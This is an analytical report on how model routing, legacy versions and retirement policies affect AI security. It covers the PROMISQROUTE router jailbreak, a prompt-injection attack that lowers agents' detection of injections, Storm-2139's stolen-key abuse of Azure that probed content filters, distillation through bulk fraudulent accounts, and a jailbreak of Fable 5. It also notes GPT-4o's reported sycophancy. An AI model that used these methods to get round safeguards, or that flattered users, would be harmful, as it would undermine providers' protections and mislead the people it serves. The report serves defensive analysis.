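Adversa AI's *PROMISQROUTE* describes a long jailbreak that ChatGPT refused in its default setting. When the testers added an introduction that made the request seem simple, ChatGPT complied very quickly. They then manually selected the slower "Thinking" version, which refused after almost a minute. They inferred that the introduction had made the router send the request to a smaller model with weaker safety training.

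The testers could not see which model had answered. In an earlier test, they asked ChatGPT to use GPT-4o and got a forbidden reply, but acknowledged that it might have come from a smaller version of GPT-5. They still treated the speed of the later reply as proof of a smaller model. But a model can also reply faster because it spends less time reasoning, and the added words may have changed how the same model responded. Adversa AI reports individual examples and no success rates, so the different outcomes could partly be due to chance.

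The company could have distinguished between these explanations by sending the jailbreak many times, with and without the introduction, to each model under a fixed name. If the introduction also made the jailbreak work on a fixed model, the router would not be needed to explain the result. The Thinking version's refusal suggests that the quick option was easier to jailbreak, but not that a legacy model such as GPT-4 had answered.

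Adversa AI's account includes no response from OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues present the attack as a real case, but they cite it as news and did not test GPT-5, so their paper doesn't independently confirm it. They also repeat the claim that routing saves OpenAI about $1.86 billion a year. Adversa AI based that figure on its own guesses about how requests were divided among the models, and warned readers not to take them as fact.

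In Zhang and colleagues' tests, readable text moved some harmful requests to the weak model, but the effect varied greatly between routers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar ChatGPT's router is to the ones tested, so the experiments neither confirm nor rule out the attack.

### Sending risky requests to an older model on purpose

A provider can also use an older model as a precaution. When a classifier flags a request to the newest model as risky, the provider passes the request to an older, less capable model instead of refusing it. The older model can still help with an innocent request, and should be less useful to someone planning serious harm.

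A fallback is attractive because classifiers flag many innocent requests. If 100 out of a million requests are attacks, and a classifier flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of everything else, it will flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 innocent requests. Refusing every flagged request would annoy many customers, whereas a fallback gives most of them a usable answer.

The fallback reduces risk when the older model's limited ability outweighs any weakness in its safeguards. In the earlier example of harm weighting, the expected harm per attack was 0.10 on the new model and 0.06 on the old one. If the classifier flags 90% of attacks, and flagged attacks are as likely to succeed as the others, the fallback reduces the expected harm to

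0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.064.

Refusing every flagged request would reduce it to 0.01. The fallback is therefore safer than letting the new model answer, but less safe than refusing.

The fallback can increase expected harm when the attack doesn't require a capable model. For the hijacked email assistant, expected harm was 0.003 on the new model and 0.06 on the old one. The same fallback would raise expected harm from the new model's level to about 0.054, or 18 times as much. An attacker could also include suspicious text to reach the older model, even if the provider no longer offers that model by name. A provider that uses this design has to keep testing and protecting the fallback model as long as it remains in use.

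In applications that use tools, a classifier that checks only the user's request can't detect an injection that arrives later in a web page or email. Bhatti and Vaddina estimated how much a perfect router could help if it had to choose the model before the task began. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection against agents, it would reduce the rate of harm by at most two percentage points compared with the best single model.

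The provider could instead switch models when the agent notices an injection during the task, but this depends on the agent noticing reliably. Bhatti and Vaddina found that an attacker who knew which model was running could choose wording that lowered GPT-5.4's rate of recognising injections by 19.6 points. They used logged runs to estimate the attack's effect on a system that hands flagged tasks to another model. The attack raised or lowered the estimated harm depending on the fallback model. It can lower harm when the fallback is more vulnerable than the original model, because hiding the injection also prevents the switch. The estimate assumed that the agent would notice the injection before taking any action, which a real agent might not do.

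The results for ordinary harmful requests also suggest limited gains from choosing a model by predicted safety. On unfamiliar categories, a router produced 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points less harm than the single model that had looked safest in training. With two models to choose from, the router sent every unfamiliar request to that model in 91% of cases. But these tests counted every harmful reply equally, so they could not measure the main benefit of falling back to an older model, which is that its harmful replies may be less useful.

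## Surveys of old versions in service and of what retirement does

A provider can retire an old model that it decides is not worth the risk, but large providers have many old models. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's schedule of upcoming shutdowns had 34 entries for models that the company had deprecated but still served. They included chat models, image generators and speech software, and some were not due to shut down until April 2027. Other superseded models, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, still had no shutdown date in December, according to TecAdmin's developer guide *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

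Outsiders can learn from such a schedule which names they can call, but not exactly what system runs under each name or whether the provider's published safety tests apply to that system.

### What outsiders can learn about a version

Abraham and Bucknall built their Silent Updates Scorecard to measure this gap. They define a silent update as a change in a system's behaviour that the provider does not publicly link to a version and a date. They scored nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about version names, records of changes, retirement and safety evaluations, with a maximum score of 37 points. They assessed seven hosts on four questions.

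When no company seemed to meet a criterion, the researchers searched for counterexamples before settling on zero. A single rater scored the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported those scores but did not score the companies independently, so the study doesn't measure how often two raters would have agreed.

The average developer earned 44% of the available points. OpenAI earned the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8, though Meta's API was behind a waiting list for part of the study. The results that bear most on old versions are these:

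| What an outsider can find out | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| A version or date from the model's name | 9 |
| How to request a snapshot that won't change | 5 |
| Which snapshot each alias now points to | 2 |
| Which snapshot the safety evaluation tested | 1 |
| Whether the model now answering is the one evaluated | 0 |

The single developer in the fourth row is Anthropic, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 names the released snapshot, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

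Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results for their models, and six compare one version with another, but it can be unclear which available version the results describe. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot dated August 7, 2025. The report doesn't say which of its results, if any, came from that snapshot. Even a dated name in an API reply wouldn't prove that the tested system was the one running, because the provider writes that name and outsiders can't inspect the weights, system prompt or filters behind it.

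Attackers hardly need this information, since they can try an attack and see whether it works. The gap matters more to customers deciding whether an old snapshot is safe to keep using. Eight of the nine developers keep a public record of changes, but only two of them flag changes that affect safety. Customers may not be free to run their own tests either, because six developers have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it, though these terms are more likely to stop honest researchers than criminals.

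The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence that a company has secretly weakened a model. The scorecard also does not count how many old versions each company serves.

### Different hosts, different end dates

A model retired from its developer's own API may remain available elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days past its retirement date on Anthropic's API, and they found a longer gap for the March 2024 version of Cohere's Command R. Cohere retired that model on September 15, 2025, and Bedrock listed it until August 19, 2026, 338 days later. Both Bedrock end dates were still in the future when the paper appeared, so they are scheduled dates, not observed shutdowns.

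Other companies sometimes drop a model before its developer does. The code-sharing site GitHub sells a programming assistant called Copilot, which stopped offering GPT-4.1 on June 1, 2026, according to GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026). That was more than seven months before OpenAI's own shutdown date. GitHub calls a model "deprecated" after removing it, whereas OpenAI uses the word for a model that is still available.

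Attackers can keep using an old model until the last provider retires it. For example, Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku directly in April, but the model remained available through Bedrock, where Murphy and colleagues had already fine-tuned it to comply with harmful requests. It is unclear whether Bedrock still accepted new fine-tuning jobs for the model by then.

The hosts may run the same model differently. Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format that it names publicly. Groq serves the same weights but doesn't disclose the precision it uses, and none of the other five hosts publishes this detail either. Lower precision saves memory but can change a model's answers, so the results of a safety test on one host may not fully apply to another.

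Replicate, another of the seven hosts, keeps better records. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files that changes if the files do. A tester who notes the hash can later check whether the files are still the same.

### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and at least three months for image generators and specialised variants, such as those for programming. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten all of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. The August 2026 version of the policy, *Deprecations*, promised as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases. By November, OpenAI had removed that sentence and moved image generators into the three-month class.

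*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model and publishes dates before which it will not retire its current ones. Google publishes the earliest date on which it may shut down a generally available Gemini model, and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews. Kim's summary mentions no safety exception at either company.

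These are minimum periods for ordinary customers, and some OpenAI customers may get longer through dedicated capacity (computing power reserved for one customer). OpenAI doesn't publish which models it has kept running this way or for whom. A model removed from the public list may therefore still serve a few customers, and someone who steals one of their keys might be able to reach it too.

A long notice period gives customers time to test a replacement, but it also gives attackers the same extra time with the old version. A provider with a safety exception can retire the model early if it finds a serious weakness.

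### The shutdowns of October 2026 and January 2027

On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced what Kim describes as the largest set of retirements so far. On October 23, it would shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first snapshot of GPT-4o and several reasoning models, including o1 and o4-mini. It would also remove customers' fine-tuned versions of several of these models. Customers had 184 days' notice, in line with the policy.

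The shutdown seems to have happened on time. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1. TecAdmin reports the same for o3-mini and o4-mini, and by mid-November OpenAI had removed the whole group from its list of upcoming shutdowns. None of these sources describes testing the retired models by sending them a request.

OpenAI's records are sometimes inconsistent about which models are still running. Its August list showed one GPT-4 preview as both shut down on March 26 and due for shutdown on October 23. It also listed a March 2025 speech model as shut down in July, but the November list had that model in service until January 6, 2027. Developers complained about similar confusion in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, where one pointed out that the April email named an alias but not the snapshot behind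 it. These may be clerical errors, and OpenAI's internal inventory may be accurate, but customers have only the public list to tell them which models are still reachable.

OpenAI gave much less notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down both models and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, 92 days later. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice, and it was still following that policy two weeks earlier, when it gave GPT-5.1 until April 1.

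OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule for the shorter period. It may have used its exception for safety or compliance, though it doesn't say so. Or it may have treated the models as specialised variants, for which 92 days is enough, but its examples of that class are chat, programming and research versions, and GPT-4o is none of these. The timing also fits the closure of self-serve fine-tuning eight days earlier. A developer's list in *Deprecation notice* shows these four as the only chat models that customers could still fine-tune after the October shutdown. That would explain why OpenAI wanted to retire them together, but not why it didn't announce the date in July.

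On October 30 someone started a thread on OpenAI's forum, complaining in the title that the January shutdown came "without required notice". The thread had no replies by November 23. On December 4, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed the shutdown for January.

### When developers replace a retired model

To find out how retirement affects applications, Kim searched GitHub for commits (recorded code changes) from 2024 to September 2026 whose messages named a retired model or endpoint together with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects.

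Software then matched the commits to retirements that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had announced. It removed a third of the candidates because they moved to the retiring model instead of away from it. That left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models or endpoints that had already shut down.

Two people independently read a sample of 300 matches and judged only 62% to be real migrations. The rest were mostly updates to lists of models, or commits that happened to mention the name. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after, so counting every match would overstate the share of developers who migrated in time.

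Kim corrected for this by weighting each group of commits by the share that were real migrations, using separate rates for each provider. This raised the estimated share of migrations made after shutdown from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a search finds 280 commits before shutdown and 720 after, so 72% are late. If 40% of the early commits and 70% of the late ones are real migrations, 112 and 504 remain, and the late share rises to 82%.

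The paper's summary describes these late migrations as coming after the application had started to fail, but its detailed results show this clearly for only some of them. Of the real migrations after shutdown, the two readers classed 40% as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault and 14% as tidying up. This means that only about a third of all migrations were clearly repairs to something the shutdown had broken. Some of the other applications may have broken without the developer saying so, and some may not have been in use.

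Only 27% of the late migrations came within a month of the shutdown, and 55% came within three months. In 8% of the real migrations that the readers checked, the application had hidden the failure from its users. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything. In an application that uses a model to screen messages, the same kind of error handling might let every message through when the check fails. Kim doesn't report a case of that.

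### Whether longer notice helps

After the correction, 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Anthropic also gave the shortest notice. Kim fitted a model of the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − 1.36 ln(n),

where p is the probability that a migration comes after shutdown, n is the number of days' notice and a is a constant. The expression p / (1 − p) is the odds of a late migration. On this estimate, doubling the notice cuts the odds by about 61%. If 89% of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, 120 days would bring the figure down to about 76%.

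Individual retirements fit this pattern only loosely:

| Model or endpoint | Days of notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 181 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Vision Preview | 183 | 97% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

With about six months' notice, the late share ranged from 59% to 97%. The Assistants API, an OpenAI interface for building chat applications, had by far the lowest late share of any retirement, but customers had to rewrite their code to leave it and may have planned ahead for that reason. Everyone affected by a retirement got the same notice, so the comparison rests on 13 retirements, and the model's estimate is less precise than its thousands of commits make it look. Across those 13, the correlation between notice and late migration was −0.53 (p = 0.06), which is suggestive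 but weak evidence that longer notice causes earlier migration.

How firm a retirement date is may matter, as well as how far away it is. In the first week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, there were 25 times as many migrations as usual. Google moved its shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026, and migrations from that model stayed at 23 to 29 a week for months, with no jump after the shutdown. Kim can't tell whether Google switched the model off gradually or the projects in the sample depended on it less.

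### What the commits leave out

Kim's search covers only public code. Most businesses keep their code private, and large companies may plan their migrations better or worse than the projects on GitHub. The search also misses developers who changed models without naming the old one, and applications that nobody ever repaired. GitHub limits how many results a search returns, so its data for busy months are incomplete. A developer may also have stopped using a model well before deleting its name from the code.

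The data also measure disruption rather than security. A commit shows when somebody replaced a model, but not whether an attacker had exploited the old one or could exploit the new one. Only 8% of the migrations that named a destination went to another company, so most customers moved to a newer model from the same provider. Newer models are not always harder to attack, so the move may not have made these customers safer.

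Most of the changes were small. In 94% of cases the developer had to edit the program because it contained the model's name, but applications that only sent prompts typically needed about six new lines, while those built on a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700 because the customer's training doesn't carry over to the replacement. Developers didn't seem to get better at meeting deadlines with experience. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of first migrations were late, as were 73% of later ones.

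### What a provider gains from fewer versions

Each version in service adds to the testing needed when a new attack appears. A provider with ten versions, three hosts and four optional features has up to 120 combinations to check, and retiring one version removes 12 of them. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists evaluation, safety monitoring and customer support among the burdens that each extra model adds. OpenAI did not give these burdens as a reason for retiring the models.

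Cost is one reason to retire old models. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI says in general terms that it retires older models as it launches safer and more capable ones, but the reasons it gives in individual notices are reliability, easier choice for developers and declining use. It does not say in any of these notices that a model was too easy to attack.

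A retirement schedule based on age and use can remove a model that resists attack well. The Digital Matters checklist also includes the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' prompt injection competition. Its removal shortens Anthropic's list of available models, but customers who relied on its resistance have to test whether the replacement resists attack as well. No source here compares the number of successful attacks before and after a shutdown, so the security benefit is an inference from having fewer routes to attack and defend.

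### What customers and researchers lose

A replacement never behaves exactly like the model it replaces. In April 2025, when developers were asking about the future of o3-mini, Willison (2025) reproduced a comment by Ted Sanders of OpenAI. Sanders said that a provider can't prevent a new model from doing worse on some prompts, especially those a developer had adjusted to suit the old one. OpenAI did not want to retire o3-mini while developers still found it valuable, but it announced the retirement a year later.

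The replacement may also cost more. TecAdmin lists GPT-5 mini at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. The model that OpenAI recommends instead costs $1 and $5, although a cheaper alternative exists for simple work.

When a provider retires a model, researchers can no longer repeat experiments on it. Carlini and colleagues extracted the hidden sizes of five OpenAI models, and OpenAI scheduled the last three for shutdown on September 28, 2026. Nobody with ordinary API access can now check the attack on those models. In October 2026, somebody on OpenAI's forum asked for saved outputs and test results from a 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI had shut down two years earlier.

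This loss particularly affects security research, because a fair comparison needs fresh attacks on both the old and new versions. Once the old version is retired, testers can only compare their results on the new one with published figures, which came from different attacks and judges.

### The long retirement of GPT-4o

Pressure from users can keep an old version in service, as it did with GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Users objected, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored GPT-4o for paying customers and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

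OpenAI (2026) announced the second removal of GPT-4o on January 29, 2026, and carried it out on February 13. It explained that people had wanted time to move their work and had preferred the model's warmth, and that newer models now offered more control over personality. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Fortune (2026) put that small share at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The Greek news site Liberal.gr, relaying a TechCrunch report, gave 800,000, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's percentage describes daily use, so a daily total is the better base, but Fortune's daily total is only an estimate.

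Some of these users had become strongly attached to the model. Fortune quotes one who felt that GPT-4o had understood them in a way that other models did not. The same quality had drawn criticism. Liberal.gr mentions lawsuits that link GPT-4o to self-harm and delusions, and reports that it scored higher than any other OpenAI model for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. VentureBeat describes an argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was itself a sign of danger, because the model pleased people so well that they resisted its removal. This safety argument for retirement concerns harm to ordinary users, not attacks by outsiders.

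Removal from ChatGPT did not end access to GPT-4o. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI let business customers keep using it in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular task. Microsoft's support site gives two further dates for Azure, depending on deployment type.

| Route to GPT-4o | End of service |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary use | February 13, 2026 |
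| Azure, Standard deployments | March 31, 2026 |
| Custom GPTs in business accounts | April 3, 2026 |
| Azure, other deployments | October 1, 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, May 2024 snapshot | October 23, 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, August and November 2024 snapshots | January 14, 2027 |

A user who wanted GPT-4o after February 13, whether for legitimate or malicious purposes, could open an API account and request it by name. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that Enterprise and Edu customers can also turn on selected older models for a limited time while they adapt to new ones.

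### Claude Opus 3 and models that outlast retirement

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service. Developers can apply to use it through the API, and Anthropic intends to approve applications liberally.

Anthropic's reasons differ from OpenAI's. It cites the loss to users and researchers, possible risks to AI safety, and possible harm to the models themselves, whose moral status it considers uncertain. Before retiring Opus 3, Anthropic interviewed the model about its preferences. Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company acknowledges that such interviews are imperfect because a model's answers depend on the setting and how the questions are asked.

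The decision keeps Opus 3, a model from March 2024, in service after its successors have replaced it. Jiang and colleagues broke Opus 3, among other models, by supplying the openings of its responses, but they used the API, where Anthropic now decides case by case who may call the model. Opus 3 is an exception so far, and Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

A model usually still exists after a company ends all access to it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, which lets it bring one back for research but also requires it to guard the files against theft. As long as the weights stay private, a provider can at least decide who uses them.

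A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer retire the model, because it cannot recall the copies. When OpenAI announced the end of its Sora 2 video models in 2026, someone on its forum asked the company to release the weights before the shutdown. Releasing them would have let people keep using the models, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn them later.

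## Incident reports: stolen access, bulk accounts and a suspended model

Retiring an old model improves security only if attackers would otherwise have used it. In the incidents that providers, security companies and journalists described between 2024 and 2026, outsiders usually got in by obtaining an account or a key. The provider's systems then treated them as customers and let them use any model available to that account or key.

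### Microsoft and Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using stolen API keys to generate forbidden images with the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. The keys belonged to several Microsoft customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on February 27, names four people, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the wider group Storm-2139.

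The group's customers needed no technical skill. They typed a description of the image they wanted into a program called de3u, which turned it into a request in Azure's format. The request went to a reverse proxy, a server that receives traffic and forwards it to another service. Together, the two programs supplied a stolen key, which customers never saw, and the address of the victim's Azure deployment, so the request appeared to come from the victim. The proxy then saved the image and passed it back.

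Azure's content filters, which check both the request and the image, still applied when someone used a stolen key. Azure also rewrites image requests by default to make them safer. According to Microsoft, de3u tried to prevent the rewriting and told users when a filter had rejected their request, which helped the group work out how to get around the filters through attempts billed to the victims.

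Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. It claims damages for at least 2,500 deliberate circumventions, which is a legal minimum, not a full count. Of the seven unnamed users in the amended complaint, four allegedly made such images. The other three gained access but do not appear to have broken the content rules.

Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, which it says stopped the group from using them after September 2024. It also got a court order to seize a website the group relied on. Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) reports that the case stayed under seal until mid-January 2025.

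These are Microsoft's allegations, and some details remain unclear. Microsoft says in the complaint that it does not know exactly how the group obtained all the keys. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, its public account of the case, it says that members found exposed credentials in public sources. Both may be true if only some of the keys came from those sources. After the seizure, people whom Microsoft suspects of belonging to the group emailed its lawyers to blame one another. The sender of one email claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft reproduced but did not confirm.

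### The trade in resold access

Storm-2139 was part of a larger trade in stolen model access, which the security company Sysdig named "LLMjacking" in May 2024. In early 2025, Sysdig found a proxy that held 55 keys for DeepSeek's models as well as keys for other services, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*. Holding many keys lets a reseller spread the traffic so no victim's bill rises enough to attract attention. Resellers also added new models quickly, including DeepSeek-R1 the day after its release.

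Other thieves look for servers that need no key. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attackers. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a supply chain in which one operation scanned the internet for exposed AI servers, another tested them, and a marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Attacks began within hours of a server appearing in public scanning databases. The honeypots show how actively people were searching, but not how many real servers they broke into.

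By September 2026 the discounts had grown. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, describes sellers offering access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at up to 97% off. Some promised a free replacement if the provider blocked the account, so a ban may only interrupt the buyer's access.

Google published the most detailed account on November 2, based partly on incidents that its subsidiary Mandiant investigated during the year. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, and some lost more than $100,000 in a day. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one supplier of stolen keys who made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That is about $2 per call, which suggests long requests to expensive models.

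The supplier provided access for a resale service called Jet Night, which charged about $60 a month for unlimited use. Google inferred that Jet Night could profit at that price only by using stolen keys. The service announced several outages, probably because victims had found the break-ins and revoked their keys. Revoking a key therefore cuts off the stolen access, but often only after the victim has run up a large bill.

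### Why one key can open many models

An API key works for every model and feature that its account or project can use, unless the owner restricts the key. Suppose a company uses one small model to sort its email, but its account has access to 20 models. Someone who steals an unrestricted key can call all 20, including old snapshots that the company has never used. If the key were restricted to the small model, the thief could call only that one.

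The victim's access tier can also affect what a thief can do with a stolen key. On Azure, for example, only customers Microsoft has approved can fully control the content filters, so a thief with one of their keys might face weaker filters than someone who opened a new account. Microsoft does not allege that Storm-2139 had such a key.

The thieves in Google's investigations most often got in with a cloud credential, which is broader than a model key because it may let its holder manage an account as well as send requests. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one group tried to create more keys and enable further services in its victims' accounts, and quickly ran up charges of over $100,000. Another attacker kept creating and deleting temporary accounts to get around request limits. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients*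 adds that intruders sometimes switched on AI services that the victim had never subscribed to.

A company is therefore exposed through models it could enable as well as those it already uses. Revoking the original credential may not be enough, because the intruder may have made others. Some companies keep keys for several providers in a single gateway. Google described one intruder who exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google expects more attacks on such software.

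Large bills can reveal a theft, but careful thieves avoid them. One group tested its stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. Limiting what each key can do protects the owner even before anyone notices the theft. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* quotes a security director who recommends keys that expire quickly and work for only one model.

### Copying Claude through bulk accounts

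An outsider who wants to copy a model can also open accounts under false pretences. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of doing this, alleging that they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

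The developers' alleged purpose was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. AI companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The table lists Anthropic's figures for each developer.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
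| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The figures average about 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their overall pattern, in which many accounts sent similar requests about the same narrow skills. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and timing.

The developers got access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. The resellers split their traffic between Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds. Using several hosts probably helped the developers, because no single company could see all the traffic.

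Anthropic tightened its checks on the routes fraudsters most often used to set up accounts, which were those for education, security research and startups. It also built software to detect coordinated accounts and shared technical evidence with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities.

Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the developers with "high confidence", using network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these claims. When TechInformed reported the accusations, none of the three developers had responded publicly or answered journalists' questions.

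According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek. Anthropic used its report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. Fortune (2026) noted a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

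The number of exchanges does not measure how much the copying helped. Anthropic claims that the developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Testing this would require comparing a model trained with Claude's outputs to one trained without them, and Anthropic reports no such comparison.

ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News, says that Anthropic had extended its accusations to seven developers by September 2026. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba operation that targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Some of the fraudulent access involved stolen credit cards and API keys. Because this is a second-hand summary, its details are less certain than those in Anthropic's February report.

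### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord channel had been using it without permission. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group got in by guessing the model's web address on the day Anthropic announced the restricted programme.

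According to Fortune (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's report, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group used information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find Mythos. Other hackers had taken that information from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training services. On April 23 Fortune reported that the group still had access and had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks.

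Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. The details of the break-in therefore come from Bloomberg's reporting. The April reports do not cover what Anthropic changed afterwards or when the group lost access.

Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, quotes an outside commentator who had heard that the users only had to change a model name. This may be another description of the guessed address. If either version is right, the contractor's access was too broad, because the system let someone with permission to use one model reach another. Keeping an address or name secret is poor protection, because anyone who guesses it can get in.

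### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12 and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its other models remained available.

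The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that several other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks.

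Anthropic tested the exploit on eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. All eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic considered all of them less capable than Fable 5, and several were older. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work, not the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

The comparison supports Anthropic's claim that someone who wanted these results could have got them elsewhere. They were still available through Anthropic's own service after Fable 5 was suspended, because the company's older models stayed online. But the test covered only the results in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show what the same technique might have got from Fable 5 on a harder target, where the newer model's greater ability would matter. Anthropic also had a strong interest in getting the order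 lifted, and it did not publish the prompts or the number of attempts.

Much less is known about the government's reasoning. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and disagreed that this justified recalling a widely used model. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, since no provider can fully prevent jailbreaks. ITPro also reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had discussed wider concerns about advanced models with officials, so the jailbreak may not have been the government's only concern.

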